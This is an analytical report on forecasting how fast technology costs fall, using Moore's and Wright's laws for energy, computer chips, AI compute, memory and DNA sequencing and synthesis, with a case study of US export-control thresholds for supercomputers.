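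The cost of coal power has a lower limit for a different reason. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, studied American plants from 1882 to 2006. The price of coal fluctuated but had no long-term trend. They point out that coal is a traded commodity, so if its price were predictably going to fall, traders could profit from the pattern until it disappeared. Fuel costs per unit of electricity still fell for about 80 years because plants became more than ten times as efficient. Average efficiency levelled off at 32–34% in the 1960s, which left the price of coal as the main influence on fuel costs. A planner should therefore ask whether each part of the cost has a physical or economic limit, even if it has been falling for decades.

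Splitting a cost into parts does not always improve the forecast, since each part needs its own estimate from limited data. Baumgärtner and Farmer tested this with 5,000 simulated histories, forecasting 15 years ahead. When both parts fell at the same rate, separate forecasts were no better than a single forecast of the total, and slightly worse with short records. When one part fell and the other did not, separate forecasts were better even with little data. Their tests on real costs had too little data to show which method is better, so the case for separate forecasts is strongest where the parts clearly follow different trends.

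### Costs in different countries

The gap between a country's other investment costs for solar power and the global average closes by about 15% a year, measured in logarithms. A country where these costs are twice the average would be about 36% above it after five years and 15% above it after ten. For wind, Baumgärtner and Farmer give a time constant of five years, but their estimate that roughly 30% of the gap closes each year implies a little over three years.

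Data errors, rather than learning between countries, could explain some of this apparent convergence, because a more normal estimate usually follows one that is too high. Total electricity costs converge more slowly because differences in sunshine and the cost of capital last much longer.

Baumgärtner and Farmer also compare different ways to count production, which few studies do. They forecast each country's other solar costs from global deployment, from its own deployment, or from time alone. The central forecasts were about equally accurate, except that those using a separate learning rate for each country, estimated from five years of data, were clearly worse. Forecasts based on global deployment gave more realistic error ranges, because the other methods implied that countries' costs would diverge when they had actually converged. A planner with a short record for one country is therefore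 better off using a learning rate estimated from many countries, unless there is good reason to think the country is isolated.

Japan protected its market and made most of its own solar panels, and after 2010 its module prices diverged from world prices. Baumgärtner and Farmer say that Chinese modules are now about six times cheaper than those in protected markets such as Japan. Trade barriers can evidently sustain price differences for years, even for a product whose price is nearly the same in most other countries.

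They use that comparison to estimate how much China contributed to cheap solar power. The cost of solar electricity fell by a factor of 1,000 from 1957 to 2005 and has fallen by another factor of 10 since, for a total factor of about 10,000. They credit China with about half of the recent factor of 10, or a factor of 5. Dividing 5 by 10,000, they conclude that China accounts for only 0.05% of the total decline.

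That division does not work for a cost that falls by percentages. The same method would assign 10% of the decline to the years before 2005 and 0.1% to the years since, leaving almost 90% unexplained. With logarithms, which both laws use, the shares are three-quarters and one-quarter. China's share is log(5)/log(10,000), or about 17% of the whole decline and 70% of the decline since 2005. At the long-run rate for modules, a fivefold fall takes about 13 years, which is a significant change to an affordability date.

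China's contribution may be smaller than a factor of 5, because without China, other exporters would probably have kept world prices below those in Japan's protected market. Some of the recent fall in prices may also be temporary. Module prices dropped by roughly two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, which Dardour and colleagues attribute mainly to a rapid expansion of Chinese factories that left manufacturers with thin profit margins. They expect upward pressure on investment costs in 2026 as China consolidates the industry and materials become more expensive.

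### Nuclear power

Experience does not always make a technology cheaper. Atouife and Jenkins cite nuclear reactors, whose costs have risen worldwide as countries built more of them, although evidence from South Korea suggests that a country can still learn from its own construction programme. Wright's law fitted to such a record would have a negative ω, and would predict that more production delays the date when the technology becomes affordable.

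New rules can make a falling cost rise. The construction cost of American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970, then rose until 1990, and McNerney and colleagues attribute the reversal at least partly to pollution controls. A forecaster in 1970 could not have predicted this from past costs alone. However, someone willing to ignore the rules would not have to pay for the controls, so rising costs for law-abiding builders do not necessarily mean that a restriction will last longer.

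## Computer chips and DNA: when the pace of decline changes

As with coal plants, long trends in computing and biotechnology have broken, sometimes by factors of hundreds, because of new methods or surges in demand. Moore's law cannot represent such a break because μ is constant. Wright's law can follow a change of pace if production changed pace too, but a new method can cut costs without any earlier rise in output.

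### Transistors, memory chips and hard disks

Of the 51 products that Lafond and colleagues studied, three kinds of computer hardware became cheaper fastest. (DRAM is the main working memory of computers and phones.)

| Product | Years of data | μ | r | ω | Learning rate | Wait for a tenfold fall | Time to notice that μ has halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.849 | 44% | 4.6 years | 4 years |
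| DRAM | 37 | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.680 | 38% | 5.2 years | 12 years |
| Hard disks | 19 | 0.593 | 0.608 | 0.911 | 47% | 3.9 years | 4 to 5 years |

The last column comes from the random-walk model. Under that model, even a planner who knew the old rate exactly would need about (4K/μ)² years of new data before a halved rate differed from it by two standard errors. DRAM prices are so erratic (K is 0.383) that this takes 12 years. By then, a price forecast made when the slowdown began would be too low by a factor of about 14.

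The learning rates are high partly because of the choice of unit. Hard disk production grew by about 80% a year, which is possible only if the figures count storage capacity rather than drives. The cost of storage fell just as fast, so buyers spent about the same each year and got more storage for it. When spending is constant, output rises in proportion as cost falls, so r equals μ and the fitted exponent is 1, regardless of what made the cost fall. Spending on transistors did grow, but only by about 9% a year. A high learning rate for a component is therefore poor evidence that limiting its production would keep it expensive.

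### Cheaper computation, more expensive chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured how much performance buyers got per dollar from the processors that train and run AI models in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It combined estimates of sales and inflation-adjusted prices for 24 chips. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. At that rate, μ is 0.40 and the cost of computation falls tenfold every 5.8 years, somewhat slower than the old transistor trend.

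Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A planner who extended the trend in mid-2024 would have expected a tenfold fall in the price of a given level of performance to take 40 years, while one who used only the later period would have expected it to take a little over three. Three years of data cover barely one change of generation, so the 49% average is not yet a well-established trend. An earlier study by Epoch AI found a doubling every 2.07 years for the chips that AI researchers typically used and every 2.95 years for the top chips of the day. But that study compared chip models, whereas the newer series weights each chip by spending, so the difference doesn't show that progress has sped up.

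Computation has become cheaper, but the chips themselves have become more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation, and is about 200 times as powerful. The cost of an operation has therefore fallen 37-fold. If an excluded actor's task requires a fixed amount of computation, the actor can use fewer chips, run them for longer or rent them, so the date when it can afford the task depends on the cost per operation. If the task requires at least one complete modern machine, the smallest possible purchase may be becoming less affordable.

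The price of a particular chip model can fall much more slowly than the price of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, cost $30,000 that year and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7% a year. At that pace it would take more than 30 years to become ten times cheaper. An actor who wants the H100's computing power will usually get it much sooner from a later chip, so a planner who tracked only the H100's price would badly overestimate the shelf life.

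Export limits can also leave buyers with less computing performance for their money. Nvidia made the H20 for sale in China under American limits, and the estimates suggest that in early 2025 it gave about a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar. At the average pace of improvement, that gap would take almost three years to close. Epoch AI warns that prices in restricted markets are especially uncertain, and peak performance is only a rough guide to how fast a chip does real work.

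Under Wright's law, this decline depends on the boom in AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cumulative production grows at the same rate, r is 0.92, the exponent ω is about 0.44 and the learning rate is 26%. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, Wright's law would predict that a tenfold fall takes 13 years instead of 5.8. But production is again measured in computing power, which rises when chips improve even if nobody spends more on them, so the exponent probably overstates the effect of experience.

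### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory prices rose steeply in 2026. The market researcher TrendForce estimated increases in DRAM contract prices of about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together these would triple the price in nine months. At the historical rate of decline, the price would have fallen by 28%, so a Moore's law forecast from early 2026 would have been too low by a factor of about four. The error is 1.44 in natural logarithms, almost four times the typical shock for a whole year.

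Data centres for AI caused most of this. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) covers a forecast by the research firm IDC, which found that supply agreements and committed AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. Part of that increase comes from a drop in sales of cheap phones, which raises the average. IDC expects shipments of phones priced below $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Memory costs affect cheap phones most. *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that memory made up 59% of the cost of parts in phones under $400 in early 2026.

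Neither law rules out such a price rise, because both describe the cost of making a product. In the short run, price depends on how much factories can supply and how much buyers will pay. Suppose buyers want 50% more memory at the old price but factories can supply only 20% more. The price must then rise until demand falls by a fifth. If a 1% price rise cuts purchases by 1.8%, the figure Irwin and Klenow assumed for memory chips, a 13% increase is enough. If the same rise cuts purchases by only 0.2%, because data centre owners will pay much more to avoid delay, the price must triple.

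Production kept growing during the shortage. 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected DRAM shipments to rise again in the fourth quarter as manufacturers expanded and moved to more advanced processes. Under Wright's law, this extra output should lower costs a little sooner, but under either law buyers benefit only when supply catches up with demand.

The same report gives industry revenue growth of only 24.5% in the third quarter, so the average price paid probably rose by less than 40%. One likely reason is that long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of all purchases. A buyer that a restriction is meant to exclude is unlikely to have such an agreement, so it would pay the full increase.

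A shortage can therefore delay the affordability date, but a planner should not count on the delay lasting. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects quarterly increases to shrink to between zero and 5% by late 2027. IDC does not expect relief until the second half of 2028. Because the random-walk method treats the price rise as permanent, it would now put the affordability date about three years later than it did at the start of 2026. If prices return to their old trend, that date will be about three years too late. It would be safer to make a second forecast from the price before the shortage and plan for the earlier date.

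The shortage also affects the cost of AI computation, but Epoch AI's series does not yet show this because it ends in 2025 and covers only the processors in a server. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If so, the cost of a complete AI system could rise for a time even as processors keep improving.

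### Reading DNA

DNA stores information in the order of four types of chemical units, called bases. Sequencing reads that order, and synthesis makes new DNA with a chosen order. The two technologies use different machines, and their costs have changed very differently over time.

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026) gives the full series. Reading a human genome, which has about 3 billion bases, cost $95 million in September 2001 and $7.1 million in October 2007, a fall of about 35% a year. Then the centres changed from Sanger sequencing, the method behind the original Human Genome Project, to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once. By October 2011 the cost was $7,743, a fall of 82% a year since October 2007.

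After that the cost fell more slowly, by an average of 22% a year, to $562 in May 2022. Much of this fall came between April and July 2015, when a new generation of machines cut the cost by two-thirds. From then until 2022 it fell by only about 12% a year.

A Moore's law forecast made in October 2007 from the previous six years would have put the cost of sequencing a genome in October 2011 at $1.3 million, 168 times too high. It would have predicted a $10,000 genome in early 2023, more than 11 years late. Yearly changes before 2007 had a standard deviation of about 0.18, from which the random-walk formula gives a standard deviation of 0.47 for a forecast four years ahead. The actual error was 5.1, or 11 standard deviations. An error range calculated from one method's past does not account for the chance that a better method will replace it.

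Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that in 2005 the centres began listing the types of machine they used, and that NHGRI often collected figures on new machines before they entered production. Someone following those figures could have seen the change in pace coming while the published cost curve still showed steady progress.

In 2011, it was just as easy to overestimate how fast the cost would fall. A forecaster who extended the pace of 2007 to 2011 would have expected a $1,000 genome by the end of 2012, but the series first fell below $1,000 in November 2019. On the same trend, a genome would have cost a hundredth of a cent in May 2022.

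The size of the decline also depends on the unit. From October 2007 to October 2011, the cost of sequencing fell about 4,400-fold per million bases, but 920-fold per genome. The newer machines produce shorter fragments, which are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumes that these machines must read each part of a genome 30 times on average, rather than 6. It also assumes that an existing human genome is available as a guide, and leaves out most of the later data analysis. An actor who had to do that analysis, or to sequence an organism that nobody had sequenced before, would pay more.

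NHGRI's series, which is not adjusted for inflation (Our World in Data, *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, 2023), ends in 2022, when a billion bases cost about $6. *Sequencing Costs* (2025), a guide for researchers planning experiments, gives $3 for most of the latest machines in August 2025, or about $270 per genome. If the cost had kept falling at the slow pace seen since 2015, it would have been just under $4 per billion bases by then, so for most laboratories the pace of decline has not changed sharply again.

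The decline may have sped up at the cheapest end of the market. In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026), which makes sequencing machines, announced that its latest system makes a $60 genome possible. On the slow trend, a genome would have cost a little over $300. However, a seller's headline figure may leave out labour, equipment and overheads that NHGRI includes, and buyers of a finished service still pay much more. In August 2026, Human Longevity (2026) began selling a clinical-quality genome for $599.

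### Bases read as a measure of experience

Lafond and colleagues had no production data for DNA sequencing, but Wetterstrand and LoTempio's chapter now provides a substitute, the total number of bases that the NHGRI centres have read. With this count, Wright's law seems far more stable across the breaks than Moore's law. The fitted Wright's law exponent is 0.73 from 2001 to 2007, 1.01 for the next four years and 0.71 from then until 2022. Over the same periods, the Moore's law rate μ changes from 0.43 to 1.71 and then to 0.25.

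The table compares forecasts of the cost of a genome. Each uses the average rate of decline over the stated period, and the Wright's law forecasts use the output that the centres later achieved.

| Forecast | Moore's law | Wright's law | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011, from data for 2001–2007 | $1.3 million | $51,000 | $7,743 |
| May 2022, from data for 2007–2011 | $0.0001 | $184 | $562 |
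| May 2022, from data for 2001–2011 | $0.39 | $263 | $562 |

This advantage is mostly an illusion. The centres' budgets changed little, with NHGRI giving them about $124 million in 2007 and $110 million in 2011. They read more DNA because each base had become cheaper. Their output rose about 3,450-fold between the same two quarters in which the cost per million bases fell about 4,400-fold. A Wright's law forecast that uses the actual output therefore indirectly includes the effect of the new machines. A forecaster in 2007 could only have extended past growth in output and, by Sahal's identity, would have arrived at the same $1.3 million as with Moore's law.

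The same arithmetic explains the good fit after 2011. If the centres had kept spending at their 2011 rate and costs had declined steadily to their 2022 level, the total number of bases read would have grown about 45-fold. It actually grew 41-fold, so the output figures add almost no information beyond the costs and budgets.

The count is also incomplete because it starts in 2001 and includes only centres with NHGRI funding, although companies and laboratories elsewhere use the same machines and add to the manufacturers' experience. As NHGRI's programme wound down, the total grew by only 3% between November 2020 and May 2022, which would wrongly suggest that sequencing had almost stopped if the count were used to measure the world's experience.

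When the method changes, it is unclear whether experience with the old one should still count. Years of running Sanger machines taught the centres how to prepare samples and handle data, but probably little about how to build the machines that replaced them. If the count of experience restarts with the new machines, the exponent up to October 2011 is between 0.70 and 0.75 for any starting quarter in 2008, about the same as for the old method. On this reading, cost dropped suddenly and then resumed falling at the earlier rate per doubling, starting from a much smaller total. The rapid fall of those years would then be partly due to how quickly a small total doubles. This is plausible, but fixed budgets distort these exponents too, and neither law would have predicted the sudden drop.

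### Writing DNA

Synthesis matters more than sequencing for most restrictions in biotechnology, because being able to read a dangerous gene doesn't enable someone to make it. The best-known prices come from the analyst Robert Carlson, who began collecting them in 2000, largely by phoning people in the field. In Carlson's (2022) table, a base of a finished synthetic gene cost $4 in 2003, $0.15 in 2014 and $0.02 in 2017. The price of the short strands that manufacturers assemble into genes fell much more slowly, from $0.15 to $0.05 a base over the same 14 years.

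Gene prices had fallen by about 26% a year up to 2014. Extending that trend would have given $0.06 a base in 2017, three times Carlson's figure. Extending the 2003–2017 trend to 2026 would give less than a tenth of a cent. But BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) found four suppliers advertising genes at $0.07 to $0.15 a base in August 2026, at least a hundred times that forecast.

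Carlson's figures come from price surveys and interviews, which may include discounts that suppliers don't advertise, and the products may differ in length or quality, so comparing his figures with advertised prices doesn't show that genes have become several times more expensive since 2017. But even the lowest advertised price in 2026 is about half of Carlson's price for 2014. For a buyer who pays list price, the rapid decline seems to have ended about a decade ago.

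Carlson gives a reason to expect slower progress in writing DNA than in reading it. A better computer chip needs more transistors, so demand for transistors has grown with each generation. A company that has designed a useful gene needs only one copy, because the organism carrying it copies it as it grows. Carlson estimated in *On DNA and Transistors* that the whole industry wrote about 1 billion bases of genes and 4.8 billion bases of short strands in 2014. In the same year, the NHGRI centres alone read more than 60,000 times as many. Carlson (2018) adds in *Competition and the Future of Reading and Writing DNA* that several technologies competed to read DNA, while a single one dominated writing.

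Wright's law would predict slow progress when volumes are small, but the data cannot test it properly. A researcher without suppliers' figures has to estimate the number of bases written by dividing the industry's revenue by the price per base, which puts price on both sides of the comparison. According to Carlson, total revenue hardly grew in the decade to 2022, so the estimated output would rise about as fast as the price fell, and the exponent would again come out near 1 whatever made the price fall.

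DNA prices are also an unreliable guide to the cost of making DNA. Carlson says that suppliers have often sold it at a loss, some to attract customers for other services, and that many went bankrupt. The price could therefore rise without any change in the technology if a supplier closed or stopped accepting losses. A planner who mistook the low price for the production cost would underestimate what a determined actor would have to spend to make DNA.

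Carlson's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) reports that manufacturers can now assemble genes from DNA strands made in tiny amounts on arrays, surfaces that hold many different sequences at once. People in the industry quote prices for these strands from $0.00001 to $0.001 a base, a hundredfold range, and nobody has published relevant performance figures for new synthesis machines since 2008. At the rate gene prices fell from 2003 to 2017, a hundredfold drop would take 12 years.

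## Forecasts behind US export limits on fast computers

The United States has long restricted exports of fast computers to keep them out of foreign weapons programmes. Ordinary computers kept reaching the restricted speeds, so officials repeatedly had to decide the speed above which an exporter needed a licence. Between 1995 and 2001 they set this limit with the help of forecasts of when machines of a given speed would be too common to control. The dates in those forecasts have long passed.

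### The licensing threshold

Officials rated each computer in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which they calculated from its hardware. The rating roughly measures raw speed and does not show how well a machine performs a particular task. *Export Controls* (1998), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, rates a desktop PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at about 408 MTOPS.

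In 1991 the United States and Japan, then the main suppliers, agreed on a threshold of 195 MTOPS. The US government raised it to 1,500 in February 1994. In January 1996 it raised the threshold again and sorted countries into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Never |
| 2 | South Korea, Latin America, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
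| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Virtual embargo |

A threshold of this kind turns the affordability question around. Instead of asking when a fixed capability would become affordable, officials asked how much performance a buyer of ordinary means could get in a given year. If the cost of computing falls at a rate μ, the performance that a fixed budget buys grows at the same rate. A threshold P, set above the level A that excluded buyers can already get, therefore has a shelf life of

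T = ln(P/A) / μ

### The Stanford forecast of 1995

The 1996 thresholds drew heavily on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) looked for a lower and an upper limit for the threshold. The lower limit was the performance of the fastest computers whose spread the government could not effectively control. The upper limit came from military tasks that still needed faster computers. A threshold between the two would be enforceable and useful.

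They judged how controllable a computer was by six factors:

- its size, since a small machine is easy to move and needs no special room
- its age, since owners replace and resell older machines
- how easily a user can add processors without the manufacturer's help
- the number of units in use
- whether the manufacturer sells directly or through dealers
- the price of the cheapest version

(GAO's summary lists computing power instead of age.) Manufacturers' estimates of the number of units at which tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The study put an important price boundary at about half a million dollars, because many universities and company departments could approve a purchase below that. One Silicon Graphics computer cost $1.2 million with 18 processors but $128,000 with two. A buyer could import the small version legally and add processors later.

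Goodman and colleagues then assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, when many units are in use and a second-hand market has begun. This gave a lower limit of about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. They expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The 1997 figure required little extrapolation because it was based on machines that manufacturers were already introducing in 1995. The two-year lag was uncertain, and Goodman and colleagues acknowledged that it might be only one year for some models, which would have brought the 1997 level forward to 1996.

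The forecast rose unevenly, by 14% in the first year and 58% in the second, because it followed the launch of particular models. Its average growth over the two years was equivalent to doubling every 2.3 years, or a μ of about 0.30. Starting from the 4,800 MTOPS available in 1996, the formula predicts that available performance would reach the new 7,000-MTOPS threshold for civilian buyers in about 15 months. The 2,000-MTOPS threshold for military buyers was already out of date because, according to the study, even machines twice as fast were uncontrollable. Officials told GAO that they had chosen 2,000 to be conservative, but could not produce a record of how they had reached that figure.

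By 1995 manufacturers had sold only a few dozen machines of around 7,000 MTOPS, each for several million dollars. Goodman and colleagues also made a rough forecast that the price would fall below $1 million within one to three years. If the starting price was $3 million, that implies a fall of between 31% and 67% a year. They did not estimate this rate from past prices, and the range is too wide to be much use for setting a date.

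For the upper limit, they found one group of military tasks that needed at least 7,000 MTOPS and another, which included detailed weather forecasting for military operations, that needed at least 10,000. But a large share of the research and design tasks they examined needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so the restriction had already lost its effect on those tasks. They also noted that a fixed task tends to need less computing power as programmers find better methods. A hardware limit can therefore lose its effect sooner than hardware trends alone suggest.

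### Whether 7,000-MTOPS machines became uncontrollable by 1997

GAO reviewed the decision in 1998 and found that the study contained no data to support the claim that these computers were uncontrollable, and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. The missing estimate was a serious gap because the study defined controllability partly by what government and industry were willing to spend. The study also had not assessed how countries such as China could use the machines, although its sponsors had asked for this. Goodman told the auditors that the government did not collect the necessary data.

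GAO also looked for suppliers outside the United States. Two of the three Japanese manufacturers that competed worldwide said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and the third gave no usable figures. A German company had made several sales to those countries, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. China and India had built machines that US officials believed could reach about 2,500 and 2,000 MTOPS respectively. One official said Russia had never built one faster than 2,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

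The authors disagreed with the criticism of their evidence and considered their information sufficient for their theoretical approach, GAO's witnesses told senators in the hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). The authors had no figures for how many machines were in use at each performance level. According to the same witnesses, they were less certain about their definition of "uncontrollable" and admitted that they had not met its terms when they applied it to machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, added that companies had given the authors much confidential data that they could not publish.

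Reinsch mainly argued that GAO had correctly answered the wrong question. GAO had asked whether foreign manufacturers could supply such computers in quantity, but Reinsch thought it should have asked whether an excluded country could get a few American ones. A weapons programme might need only four, five or ten machines, and Reinsch's staff had found websites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering second-hand computers, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS. GAO's review gives his argument some support. Foreign officials said they did not enforce American limits on reselling unlicensed American machines, and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had illegally obtained 17 computers from an IBM subsidiary. Neither fact shows how easily a buyer could get a machine of 7,000 MTOPS.

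Reinsch also told the senators that the market had confirmed the 1995 forecast. He was broadly right about technical progress. By August 1998 manufacturers were producing tens of thousands of 1,800-MTOPS chips, and a 7,000-MTOPS machine needed only a few of them.

The sales figures are less clear. In his written statement, Reinsch said that manufacturers had sold a few thousand computers of between 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. That many would be hard to track by the study's standard, but the figure is from September 1998, and many of the machines may have been below 7,000. GAO counted 3,967 fast computers exported from January 1996 to September 1997, about 85% of them between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. Civilian buyers in China could import machines of up to 7,000 without a licence, but GAO's witnesses said that all 77 that China bought were below 5,000. Machines of 7,000 MTOPS existed in 1997, but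 they were probably not yet common.

Sales after 1996 are also a poor test of the forecast, because officials relaxed the export limit in the expectation that fast computers would spread, and this helped to increase sales. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, so the number of fast computers abroad depended partly on what the US government allowed. After it raised the threshold, exports of these machines rose from 815 in fiscal year 1996 to 3,330 in fiscal year 1997. Most went to friendly countries, and sales would probably have grown even without the change.

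In a 1998 follow-up study, which the U.S. Departments of Commerce and Defense released together, Goodman and two colleagues again found very rapid progress. They thought officials could deal with later upgrades by licensing each machine according to the highest performance it could reach. The disagreement over foreign supply continued, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the president's latest justification for higher thresholds implied more foreign supply than the government's own commissioned study supported. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system "ineffective" in its subtitle. The two findings are consistent because a restriction can fail even when no foreign manufacturer offers an alternative.

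### The servers that arrived late

In January 2002 the president raised the threshold for tier 3 countries from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. His report to Congress in December 2001 had justified the change by forecasting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would be widely available in early 2002. Such a server would come close to 190,000 MTOPS, and the report named ten companies as producers.

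GAO checked with all ten companies for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, was making a 32-chip Itanium server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one. IT World Canada reported that Hewlett-Packard, the chip's biggest backer, had not yet released a server with more than 16 chips. A 16-chip machine would have reached roughly half the new threshold, or slightly more than the old one.

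The technical part of this forecast was correct, since the chip existed and Unisys had shown that a company could build the server. The mistake was to assume that nine other companies would launch the same product within a few months. Nobody could have predicted from trends in chip performance whether they would, because that depended on each company's plans and on whether it expected enough customers.

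Officials could have found this out by asking the companies, as GAO did. Defense Department officials said industry representatives had told them the market would be "flooded" with these servers. The Commerce Department looked at manufacturers' websites but did not formally study foreign supply. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had requested the higher threshold in August 2001, and its members stood to gain from an early date. Planners should be wary of a forecast that comes mainly from sellers of the restricted product.

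Predicting too early a date is usually safer than predicting too late a date, but it is more dangerous when officials use the forecast to lift a restriction. If performance doubles every 18 months, raising the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS equals 21 months of progress. If most manufacturers reached that level at least a year later than forecast, the government gave up more than half of the delay that the old threshold might still have provided.

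That delay may have had little value, because the government could not say what tier 3 countries would do with the faster machines. Congress had required the president to assess the military uses of computers between the old and new thresholds and their effect on national security. GAO found little analysis of either, but noted that the change would let these countries buy computers they had found difficult to build themselves.

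### Linking smaller computers

The State Department accepted several of GAO's criticisms but thought they missed the main point. It argued that the government could no longer control fast computers effectively, because a country could link smaller ones together to get the same performance. The Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that the capabilities of a linked system were not comparable to those of a single fast computer. The State Department's argument was probably a better reason for raising the threshold than the predicted large supply of servers, but the president's report did not mention it.

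Simply adding up the computers' ratings supports the State Department's position. GAO calculated in 1998 that the 3,967 exported computers had the same total rating as about 37,000 Pentium II PCs, or roughly nine PCs per exported computer. By the same arithmetic, about 465 of those PCs would equal the 2002 threshold.

But adding up ratings leaves out the time that linked computers spend waiting for data from one another. Goodman and colleagues had reported in 1995 that the networks joining separate workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a single parallel computer, in both the amount of data they carried and the delay in carrying it. This hardly mattered for tasks that divide into independent pieces, such as some kinds of image analysis, but it mattered a great deal for weather prediction, where each part of the calculation repeatedly needs results from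 the others. Goodman and colleagues therefore decided not to let linked workstations set the lower limit, even though nobody could control the sale of workstations.

Better networks could narrow the gap between linked workstations and supercomputers. The study cites a simulation of chemicals in the air over Los Angeles in which 256 linked workstations outperformed a 16-processor Cray supercomputer, but only with a fast network and specially designed software.

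Each department could therefore be right about a different kind of task. If a task divides easily, it costs roughly the price of an ordinary computer times the number needed, and a limit on single fast machines gives almost no protection. If a task doesn't divide easily, the planner also has to forecast the cost of a fast network and of people who can write the software. Those costs may fall more slowly than the price of a PC. The MTOPS threshold applied equally to both kinds of task.

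GAO reported in 2002 that government and industry officials considered MTOPS an outdated measure. In February 2006 the president replaced it with a formula that gives performance in Weighted TeraFLOPS (a teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second) and set a new threshold. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the accompanying report again did not fully address foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. A better measure of speed does not help a planner who doesn't know who can get a machine and what they could do with it.

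### How fast the threshold rose

The threshold rose 974-fold, or almost ten doublings, from 195 MTOPS in 1993 to 190,000 in January 2002. GAO counts this as an eight-year period, which gives a doubling time of just under ten months. At the hearing, Reinsch had described Moore's law as a doubling of chip performance every 18 months. At that rate, the threshold would have risen only 40-fold, to about 7,900 MTOPS. The transistor and memory prices discussed earlier halved at a similar pace, about every 17 to 19 months.

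Much of the difference comes from the choice of starting date:

| Starting point | Rise to 190,000 MTOPS | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 195 MTOPS, just before the increase of February 1994 | 974-fold | 10 months |
| 195 MTOPS, from the 1991 agreement | 974-fold | 13 months |
| 1,500 MTOPS, from February 1994 | 127-fold | 14 months |
| 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, from January 1996 | 27-fold | 15 months |

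By 1993 the threshold of 195 was badly out of date. Some workstations already exceeded it, so the first increase was partly a correction for past progress. Even after that, the threshold rose faster than chip performance, probably because manufacturers were putting more chips into each machine. Goodman and colleagues reported that the performance of one common type of multiprocessor workstation grew a hundredfold in the three years after its introduction.

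The premature increase of 2002 also shortens the doubling time. If officials had waited until January 2003, when more manufacturers expected to have such servers, the last row would show a doubling time of almost 18 months. This close match to chip performance is partly luck, because officials chose both the starting and the final threshold.

The Stanford study forecast much slower growth. Extending its pace of one doubling every 2.3 years gives an uncontrollable level of about 29,000 MTOPS in January 2002, less than a sixth of the new threshold. The study predicted only that the level would exceed 16,000 by 2000, so it was not necessarily wrong. It also warned that few detailed projections would hold for much longer than a year and recommended a review at least every 12 months. For a product that improves this quickly, frequent reviews are probably more useful than a better long-range forecast.

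### Time, production and access

These forecasts resembled Moore's law more than Wright's. They linked performance to dates, and neither the Stanford team nor the officials estimated a learning rate. The Stanford study counted units sold, but only because each unit was harder to track when more were in use, even if the price stayed the same.

Ignoring the restriction's effect on production was reasonable in this case. Tier 3 countries bought 220 of the 3,967 computers GAO counted, or 5.5%. If cumulative production grew as fast as it did for transistors, losing that share of the market would have delayed progress by about five weeks under Wright's law. The true delay would have been shorter, because GAO didn't count American buyers and the machines used many of the same chips as ordinary workstations.

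Production could still have moved elsewhere. Reinsch predicted that if Congress shut American companies out of a market, South Korean, Taiwanese and European rivals would be competing at the high end within 9 to 12 months. The limits in force were too mild to test his prediction. GAO auditors, testifying on a companion review, *Export Controls*, said American manufacturers had reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries.

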